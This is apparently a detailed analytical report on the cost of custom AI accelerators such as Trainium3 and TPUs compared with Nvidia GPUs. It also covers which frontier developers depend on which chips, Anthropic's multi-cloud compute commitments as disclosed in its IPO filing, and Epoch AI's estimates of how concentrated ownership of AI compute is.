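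Electricity is a smaller part of the bill. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws one kilowatt, including its share of cooling, uses 8 cents of electricity an hour. Halving that would save 4 cents, compared with the $1.26 gap between Trainium3 and the GB300. Efficiency matters more where a company cannot get enough power, because more efficient chips let it sell more tokens from the same site. According to Amazon's summary of his 2026 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that AWS still could not meet all its demand after adding 3.9 gigawatts in 2025.

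It is unclear whether custom chips are more energy-efficient than GPUs. Amazon says Trainium3 UltraServers are four times as energy-efficient as their predecessors, but this doesn't compare them with GPUs. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as its own Blackwell systems in demanding agent workloads, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*.

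The last source of savings is the fit between chip and workload. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) rated Trainium best on cost per unit of memory bandwidth, which limits the speed of decode, the stage when a model generates its answer. Trainium3 reads 4.9 terabytes a second, compared with about 8 for the GB300, but its hourly cost is low enough that it offers about 35% more bandwidth per dollar. Its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic per dollar is only 11%, so an owner saves more by using it for decode than for arithmetic-heavy work.

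### What Amazon and Google claim

Chipmakers usually express savings as "price-performance", meaning the work a customer gets per dollar. A 30% improvement lowers the cost of the same work by 23%, because 1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77. A 50% cost reduction is the same as a 100% improvement in price-performance.

Amazon has claimed an advantage for every generation:

| Chip | Amazon's claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
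| Inferentia | Up to 70% lower cost per inference | Comparable AWS instances |
| Inferentia2 | Up to 40% better price-performance | Comparable AWS instances |
| Trainium | Up to 50% lower cost to train | Comparable AWS instances |
| Trainium2 | 30–40% better price-performance | AWS's P5e and P5en GPU instances |
| Trainium3 | 30–40% better price-performance | Trainium2 |

The figure for the first Trainium comes from AWS's product page. Amazon made the Trainium2 claim at the chip's launch in December 2024, and Jassy later put the advantage at "about 30%" in his letter, which is also the source of the Trainium3 figure. Multiplying the last two rows would give Trainium3 an advantage of 70% or more, but only over the Nvidia GPUs that AWS rented out in 2024, and Nvidia has since released faster ones.

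Every "up to" figure describes the best case, and a buyer cannot tell how far the typical case falls short. The comparisons also use AWS's own GPU prices, so a customer who can rent the same GPU more cheaply from another cloud saves less by switching to Trainium.

Several of the customers Amazon cites had not yet measured any savings. At the Trainium2 launch, the data company Databricks planned to lower its customers' costs by up to 30%, and poolside, which builds coding models, expected to save 40% compared with AWS's P5 instances. A year later, Amazon listed six customers, including Anthropic, that were cutting costs by up to 50% with Trainium. It also said Decart, which generates video in real time, got four times the speed at half the cost of GPUs. TechSpot reports that Amazon has since made a $7.5 billion deal for most of Decart's technology and team, which makes Decart a less independent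 source now.

Google makes similar claims. *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, quotes Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, as claiming that TPUs offer 2.7 times the price-performance for training and 80% better price-performance for inference. The report gives no baseline, so the comparison could be with older TPUs or with Nvidia's GPUs.

### The AgentX test

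The strongest public evidence comes from AgentX, a part of InferenceX that SemiAnalysis introduced in August 2026. AgentX replays recorded sessions in which an AI agent calls tools, adds the results to a growing conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. Older benchmarks used requests of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) explain in *AgentX* that they published the data, test settings and logs, and that they check the accuracy of the model's output for every result.

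Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on November 25, 2026. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) describes the workload as 393 sessions shared by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In 44% of sessions, the agent started helper agents. The chips ran GLM-5.2/5.3 with 4-bit weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

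SemiAnalysis compared tokens per dollar at equal user speeds, measured as the minimum speed that the fastest 90% of users received. The last column below follows from Faisal's ratios and the two hourly costs.

| Tokens a second per user | Trainium3's tokens per dollar, relative to GB300 | Trainium3's tokens per chip, relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
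| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The two did almost the same amount of work per chip, and EconoTimes's headline lead of 4% matches the best row in the last column. The twofold saving therefore comes almost entirely from the lower hourly cost. Trainium3 achieved this similar output despite having about half the peak 8-bit speed. SemiAnalysis credits the way Amazon spread the model's experts across many chips. Chen and colleagues also credit the chip's design.

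Trainium3 took longer than the GB300 to start answering. The slowest tenth of requests took at least 4.5 seconds to return a first token, compared with 1.8 seconds on the GB300, according to EconoTimes. The delay matters because agents make many short requests. At 250 tokens a second, the median answer of 444 tokens takes less than two seconds to write. Chen and colleagues call Trainium3 "very competitive" on total time per request but say the delay before the first token needs work.

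Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell Ultra, delivered 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3 in Nvidia's own results on the same dashboard, though Faisal says it was not part of the direct comparison. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts its cost at $3.61 an hour, more than three times Trainium3's, so a Vera Rubin GPU would have to handle about 11 times as many tokens per hour as a Trainium3 chip. Nvidia advertises costs per token up to 35 times lower than Blackwell's. Faisal's ratios imply a gap of roughly seven times between Vera Rubin and the GB300, so the 35 times figure is probably for unusually favorable conditions.

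Amazon's cost advantage thus depends on which generation of Nvidia chips a buyer would otherwise get. A company choosing between Trainium3 and the GB300 has good reason to prefer Trainium3 for this kind of work, but a company that can get Vera Rubin in quantity does not, at least until Trainium4 arrives in 2027.

The test has limits. SemiAnalysis labeled the Trainium3 numbers an "official preview" that could still change. The hourly costs are its own estimates, although Amazon's real cost would have to be about twice as high to erase Trainium3's lead over the GB300. Amazon also prepared the submission, so the result shows what expert engineers can get from the chip. Amazon engineers, including Trainium's chief architect, taught SemiAnalysis the chip's design and helped validate the separate microbenchmarks, which test individual parts of the chip. Nvidia and AMD staff also contributed to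 AgentX, and the published logs make an unfair setup harder to hide.

The cost per token also depends on the mix of tokens. In the median request, more than 99% of the tokens are input, and most of those are very cheap because the system has already processed them in earlier steps and stored the results. If that request is typical, assigning the whole cost to output turns $0.062 per million total tokens into about $20 per million output tokens. The chips might rank differently on cost for a service that writes long answers to short questions.

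Google's TPUs have also done well. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) tested Ironwood, the seventh generation, on four models in early November 2026 and calculated the results for outside customers rather than for Google. On GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers, Ironwood produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips were cheaper than Ironwood when they used 4-bit numbers, at some loss of quality. On Kimi K3, another large open model, Ironwood roughly matched Nvidia's GB300 and did 1.15 to 2.5 times as well as four other chips. On Muse Spark Open, which Meta designed with GPUs in mind, the paper calls Ironwood only "competitive".

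Such rankings can change within weeks. After Google posted a strong result on the Qwen3.5 model, Nvidia's engineers and AI agents worked nights and weekends to improve Nvidia's result. Its first new submission was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Google's across most speeds. Shan and colleagues expect that with enough effort, Nvidia could retake a slight lead by using 4-bit numbers.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one firm, SemiAnalysis. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), an academic benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, measures agent workloads on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras. Its researchers found that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same". If they added Trainium and TPUs, the benchmark could provide a valuable check on SemiAnalysis.

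### Disappointed customers and the cost of switching

Many customers were unimpressed with Amazon's earlier chips. Business Insider obtained internal Amazon documents in 2024 (Entrepreneur reprinted the article) showing that AWS's largest customers used Trainium 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs in 2023, and Inferentia 2.7% as much. One document said large customers had "challenges adopting" the chips, partly because Nvidia's were so appealing. If Trainium had halved training costs for most customers, more of them would presumably have put up with the difficulties.

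Some customers said the chips were slow, which low adoption alone does not prove. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that, according to a later Amazon document, the AI developer Cohere found that Trainium and Trainium2 performed worse than Nvidia's H100. Stability AI, which makes image models, complained about Trainium2's response times. The AI group Typhoon found Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, up to three times as cost-efficient as Inferentia2 on some workloads. These complaints are a good reason to doubt that Amazon's earlier percentages applied to ordinary customers, but they are weak evidence of what a customer would find today because they predate Trainium3 and the new PyTorch software.

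Switching also takes engineering time. If a port costs P and the new chip cuts the bill by a share s, the customer breaks even after moving work that would have cost P/s on GPUs. For example, a company that spends $500,000 on engineers and gets 30% better price-performance, which cuts its bill by 23%, breaks even after moving about $2.2 million of work. A startup with a small bill may never reach that point, while a frontier developer reaches it within days.

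The largest customers have reason to pursue even small performance gains, since 5% of a $1 billion annual bill is $50 million. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to put great effort into "the last 5%" of the hardware's performance, according to TechSpot.

Amazon also covers some of the cost of porting, as it did for Reactor. This makes the first port cheaper, but it is hard to do for thousands of companies. AI agents can probably help small customers more with porting, but they also make it cheaper to leave Trainium.

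### Who keeps the savings

The $1.05 an hour in the AgentX comparison is Amazon's estimated cost. Customers pay AWS's price, which also has to cover its profit and the hours when nobody rents the chip. AWS could halve its costs and lower its prices by only a quarter, or not at all.

Amazon has told its shareholders that it expects to keep a substantial part of the savings from its custom chips. In his letter, Jassy wrote that Trainium would eventually save the company "tens of billions" of dollars a year in capital spending. He also expected it to raise the operating margin on inference by several percentage points compared with using other companies' chips. The margin would not rise like this if Amazon passed the whole saving on to customers.

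Customers also benefit. On Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, Jassy said that customers who used its custom chips had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). That figure includes savings from Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Amazon did not report the savings from AI chips separately. Even if all the savings had come from Trainium, they would have equaled only about 4% of the $46 billion that AWS earned in revenue that quarter.

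AWS has little reason to cut prices while chips are scarce. Jassy wrote in his letter that Trainium2 was largely sold out and Trainium3 nearly fully subscribed, and in October he said that customers took new capacity almost as soon as AWS installed it. During a shortage, the price of a Trainium instance depends mainly on what a customer would have to pay for a GPU. If supply catches up, competition could force AWS to pass on more of the savings. Very large customers can negotiate unpublished prices.

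### Why training savings are harder to establish

There is no public test of training on Trainium comparable to AgentX. Chen and Patel's autumn trial focused on whether the software worked. They wrote that Trainium had long been great for inference and a poor fit for research training. The main public figures on savings are Amazon's "up to 50%" for the first Trainium, expectations such as poolside's, and Kurian's number for TPUs.

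A good test of training would be much more expensive than one of inference. Testers can measure a system's normal inference speed quickly and repeat the test whenever the software improves. A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and its cost depends on how often the chips fail and how quickly the run resumes. The developers who know these numbers treat them as trade secrets. They also rarely train the same model on two kinds of chip, so even they may not know exactly how much they saved.

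The worked example above suggests that custom chips save less on training than on inference. Trainium3's advantage is cheap memory bandwidth, but training needs mostly arithmetic. Trainium3's arithmetic was only 10% cheaper than the GB300's in 8-bit and much more expensive in 16-bit. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because much of it is inference, so the AgentX results are a better guide to its cost.

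## Which frontier developers depend on these chips, and on what terms?

Google and Anthropic train their main models on custom accelerators. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, train mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, although OpenAI has agreed to rent a large amount of Trainium. Google owns its chips, while Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing power and must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the next ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity.

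Company announcements rarely separate training from inference. A company that says it will "train and run" models on a new cluster could use most of it for either. A contract for capacity is even weaker evidence, because the customer can decide later how to use the chips. The best evidence is a technical report that names the chips used for a particular model.

### Google

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on fifth-generation TPU v5p chips, using several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center, according to its 2025 technical report. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 also lists TPUs as the training hardware. Google serves Gemini from TPUs as well, so neither training nor serving depends on Nvidia or on another company's cloud.

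Google has to divide its TPUs between Gemini and its cloud customers. One of the largest is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. When TPUs are scarce, renting them to Anthropic leaves fewer for Google's own researchers.

### OpenAI

The clearest statements about OpenAI's training indicate that it uses Nvidia chips. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on Nvidia's GB200 systems. It rents such systems from several cloud providers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion. Anthropic's share is $110 billion, which leaves $138 billion for OpenAI.

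That remainder matches two announced deals. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion on Nvidia GPUs in Amazon's cloud. In February 2026, the companies added $100 billion over eight years, including about two gigawatts of Trainium3 and Trainium4 capacity. They linked the Trainium capacity to OpenAI's products for businesses, such as a service for running AI agents, which suggests that OpenAI will use the chips for inference and is only weak evidence that it will train its best models on them.

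Much less is public about OpenAI's terms than about Anthropic's. AIStockWire's total for OpenAI's contracts is a poor guide to what OpenAI must pay, because it includes maximums that OpenAI may never reach and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of the value. OpenAI's past dependence on Microsoft is clearer. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Cost of revenue mostly covers serving customers, so the figure suggests that most of OpenAI's inference ran in Microsoft's cloud at the time.

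Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had started renting TPUs through Google Cloud. OpenAI replied that it was testing some but had no plans to use them at scale. It is also designing its own accelerator with Broadcom. In October 2025, the two companies announced plans for ten gigawatts of these chips, with the first racks due in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. Earlier press reports said OpenAI would at first use the chip mainly for inference.

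### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, according to its 2024 paper on the models. It has mostly used its own MTIA chips to rank posts and advertisements. Press reports in February 2026 said Meta had agreed to rent TPUs from Google for billions of dollars, but a rental deal does not show which models Meta trains on them. Meta builds most of its own data centers and rents far less than OpenAI does. AIStockWire puts Meta's signed contracts at $65.2 billion.

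SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, trained its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models on Nvidia GPUs at Colossus, its cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. It owns those GPUs and does not depend on a hyperscaler's chips. In 2026 it became a cloud provider by renting capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the first deal at $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 GPUs. If the price covers only 220,000, Anthropic pays about $7.80 per GPU-hour, more than three times SemiAnalysis's estimate of a hyperscaler's cost to own and run a GB300.

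### Anthropic's training and Project Rainier

Anthropic uses more kinds of chip than any of these competitors is known to use. The 2024 model card for Claude 3 lists AWS and Google Cloud as the sources of its training hardware. In April 2026, Anthropic said that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and its stock-market filing also lists AMD GPUs among the chips that run its models. None of these statements specifies which chips are used for which Claude model.

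Anthropic's best-known Trainium cluster is Project Rainier, which Amazon built for it and started running in October 2025. Rainier began with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 7,800 UltraServers of 64 chips each, in several US data centers. Its main site is near New Carlisle, Indiana.

A Trainium2 chip reaches about 1.3 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Half a million of them reach 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, about the same as 330,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, the whole cluster could finish the 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run from the earlier example in about three and a half hours. A run a hundred times as large would take about 15 days. In practice, it would be hard to keep so many chips in separate buildings working on one model at that utilization.

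Amazon said that Anthropic would use Rainier both to build Claude and to run it. It expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips for the same two purposes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon "to train and run its Claude models" (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Anthropic can move chips between training and running models as demand changes, so any published split between the two could soon be out of date.

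According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Research includes small experiments and failed runs as well as training finished models. Anthropic's accounts do not break down this spending by chip, so most of the Trainium work could still be inference.

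### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic filed an S-1 registration statement on October 26, 2026, ahead of its initial public offering, and amended it on November 2, 10 and 17. The filing describes the company's compute contracts in far more detail than any earlier announcement did.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
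| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for blocks of capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others (later TPUs) | Estimated $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, deployment and price |

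The first three rows come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which is based on the November 2 amendment. That amendment raised Google's minimum from $114.5 billion. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports the same minimums for Google and Amazon from the November 10 amendment. The SpaceXAI and later TPU figures come from the October version of the filing, as described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

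The Google and Amazon contracts contain a "true-up" clause, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would still owe about $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. Sean calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's total compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, or about $39 billion a year at that rate. If its needs stopped growing, it would have little room to move spending away from these three suppliers.

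The SpaceXAI contracts are much easier to leave. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived, in December 2026. Ninety days at that rate would cost about $9 billion, so Anthropic could leave in 2027 after paying only a small part of the $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI has the same right, so Anthropic could lose a great deal of computing power within three months.

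### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's compute commitments at anything from under $400 billion to over $900 billion. Much of the difference comes from adding minimums, maximums, estimates and leases together.

| Total | Given by | What it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | The October minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus the SpaceXAI maximum |
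| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of signed deals, plus the estimate for later TPUs |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Signed contracts at face value, including maximums |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing |

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) calls the $389.9 billion a minimum, but Anthropic can cancel most of the SpaceXAI part. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) dates the $417 billion of deals to December 31, 2025. That date cannot be right for most of them, because Anthropic had only $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion in leases that had not started at the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

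The latest total for Anthropic's signed compute commitments is $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites this figure from the November 10 amendment, and the final prospectus repeats it. Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. About half falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Sean notes that Anthropic's table of obligations excludes the estimate for later TPUs, so those purchases would add to the total.

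Anthropic can afford the first year's $70.7 billion. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter, but it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then completed its share sale on November 20 at $83 a share, raising about $92 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The later payments depend on revenue it has yet to earn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around slow growth, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, according to EconoTimes.

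### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic has also started to lease chips and buildings without going through a cloud company, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, then build and run the data center, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first such site opened in 2026 and that Anthropic names the data center company Fluidstack as one of its partners.

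Headlines about Anthropic's "own" data centers are therefore somewhat misleading. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that would start between 2026 and 2028. It usually commits to the building first and to the chips later. The chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, while some power and data center contracts run for 20, so Anthropic can change chips several times during one power contract. But it must keep paying for the power even if it no longer needs the site.

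Forlini puts the rent under the five-year leases for Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion before interest. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the TPU, is financing part of the rent Anthropic owes it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can pay Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion.

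Forkast reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged $71 billion of debt for separate companies that buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom protects the lenders on about $30 billion of that debt if the chips lose too much value.

Anthropic Direct reduces Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies for data center space more than for chips and financing. A data center full of TPUs still relies on Google for new chips and software. In June 2026, Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* described talks about Google possibly helping Anthropic secure its data center leases.

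### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in compute contracts. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares in April and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Some of Amazon's money therefore depends on Anthropic using more of Amazon's services.

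Chip suppliers have also invested in Anthropic. In November 2025, Nvidia committed up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which also lists Anthropic's original promise to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. A private sale of a further $26 billion in shares closed together with the public one. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

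These investments bring little formal control. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its "strategic business partners" hold mainly non-voting shares, while a company the founders control has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The suppliers' influence comes mostly from the chips they provide and the conditions on their financing.

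Anthropic also sells Claude through the three clouds, on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. The cloud companies are customers too, using Claude in their own work, but they offer competing models. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning in the filing that the cloud companies might "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic adds that they could use what they learn about its business from its orders to compete with it.

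Amazon would have a lot to lose by denying Anthropic chips. Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon. But the big cloud providers depend much less on Anthropic's business than Anthropic depends on them. Anthropic's yearly commitments equal 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 4.1% of Alphabet's, Google's parent company. They equal 63% of SpaceX's revenue, which gives SpaceX a strong reason not to use its right to cancel.

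The contracts protect Anthropic's money better than its access to chips. If Microsoft delivers a block of capacity late, Anthropic can refuse to pay for it but still has to find the chips elsewhere. A supplier that favored its own models could therefore harm Anthropic by delivering late, without ending a contract.

OpenAI's suppliers also invest in it. Microsoft, its largest supplier, held about 27% of the company after an October 2025 restructuring. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI alongside the Trainium deal. Amazon now finances and supplies two developers that compete with each other and with Amazon's own models.

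### Moving work between chips

Anthropic's main technical protection against dependence on any one supplier is what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns jobs to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs across multiple clouds. According to Forlini, Anthropic says the software took years of significant investment to build.

Inference is the easiest work to move. Once engineers have prepared a Claude model for each kind of chip, Anthropic can send users' requests wherever capacity is available or cheap, and quickly shift some of them if one cloud fails or raises its prices. It can also assign experiments to whichever chips suit them. In negotiations, Anthropic can therefore threaten to leave a provider more credibly than a developer whose models run on only one family of chips.

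Each additional kind of chip also brings its own faults. In September 2025, Anthropic described three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for weeks. One was a wrong setting on TPU servers that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and another came from the TPU compiler. Anthropic wrote that each platform needs its own optimizations, and it had to check that answers were of the same quality on all of them.

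The software cannot change the contracts. If Anthropic moves so much work from Google to Amazon that it falls below Google's minimum, it pays Amazon for the new capacity and Google for the shortfall. The software also cannot find spare chips in a shortage. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded the compute available to it. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half its compute bill for the quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic said this compute cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts.

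A large training run is much harder to move than a user's request. Few suppliers have another cluster of the right size idle. Copying the model's saved state is comparatively easy, since even a model of Ergo's size takes up less than 20 terabytes, but engineers would also have to port the training code and check that the run continues normally on the new chips. If a supplier withdrew a training cluster at short notice, Anthropic could probably keep much of Claude running elsewhere while its next model fell behind schedule.

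## How concentrated is AI compute?

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of it was used for purposes other than frontier AI, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world total. Chip manufacturing is far more concentrated than chip ownership, because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the chips.

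### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of these were in TPUs, whereas the other four hyperscalers got most of their computing power from Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

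CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, was probably the sixth-largest owner. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the total, and that SpaceXAI held about 550,000. The rest belonged to dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, businesses with their own servers, research laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

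Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, then divides them among owners. Through 2025, it assigned all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and sells partly through server makers.

Nvidia discloses how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, usually about half. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. The estimates for Microsoft averaged 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's total, and Microsoft presumably bought no gaming chips, so its share of data center revenue was about 21%. Hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than smaller cloud companies, so Epoch AI raises its estimates of their chip counts by 3–6%.

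Epoch AI then compares the results with each company's capital spending. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which is unlikely during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It bases its estimates for CoreWeave and SpaceXAI on the capacity of their data centers.

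Epoch AI uses "owning" loosely in these figures because it wants to track who controls the chips. If a technology company shares a data center with outside investors, the chips count as the technology company's. Chips that OpenAI rents from Oracle count as Oracle's. The totals omit chips designed by Microsoft and Meta, as well as Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Chips smuggled into China count toward the world total but not toward China's share. The totals also include retired chips, but these make little difference because the total is growing so fast.

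According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of a typical 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom. The range for Google's whole fleet is narrower, at 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is least sure about Trainium. In March 2026, it cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. The difference equals about 720,000 H100s, or nearly 4% of the world total. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36%. Both changes came before it published its ownership figures in April, but later corrections could be as large.

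### Why the totals differ

Epoch AI has published several totals for the world's AI compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported its January figure. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave a total of about 20 million H100 equivalents for chips sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The January figure probably covered sales only up to autumn 2025, and it predated the TPU revision.

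Estimates of the hyperscalers' share also vary. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put the share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The other estimate is 71%, up from 63%. Both estimates show a similar rise, so the trend is more certain than the exact level.

Epoch AI's latest ownership figures are for the end of 2025, and most of the world's AI compute is probably newer than that. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world total tripled in 2025, as buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents. If annual additions grew 2.5-fold, buyers would add another 33 million in 2026.

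Google's share of AI compute may have risen or fallen. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the second quarter and equal to 40% of the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025. But some TPUs now go to outside buyers, so Epoch AI can no longer count them all as Google's.

### A concentration index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market with many very small companies scores close to zero. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so one company with 20% adds 400 points, while four companies with 5% apiece add a total of 100.

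| Owner | Approximate share at the end of 2025 (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 17 | 289 |
| Meta | 12 | 144 |
| Amazon | 11 | 121 |
| Oracle | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 1,204 |

Google's and Meta's shares are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of their fleets. The other three shares are a rough division of the remainder, but any plausible division gives an index between about 1,150 and 1,290. If none of the smaller owners is larger than CoreWeave, their combined 30% can add at most about 130 points.

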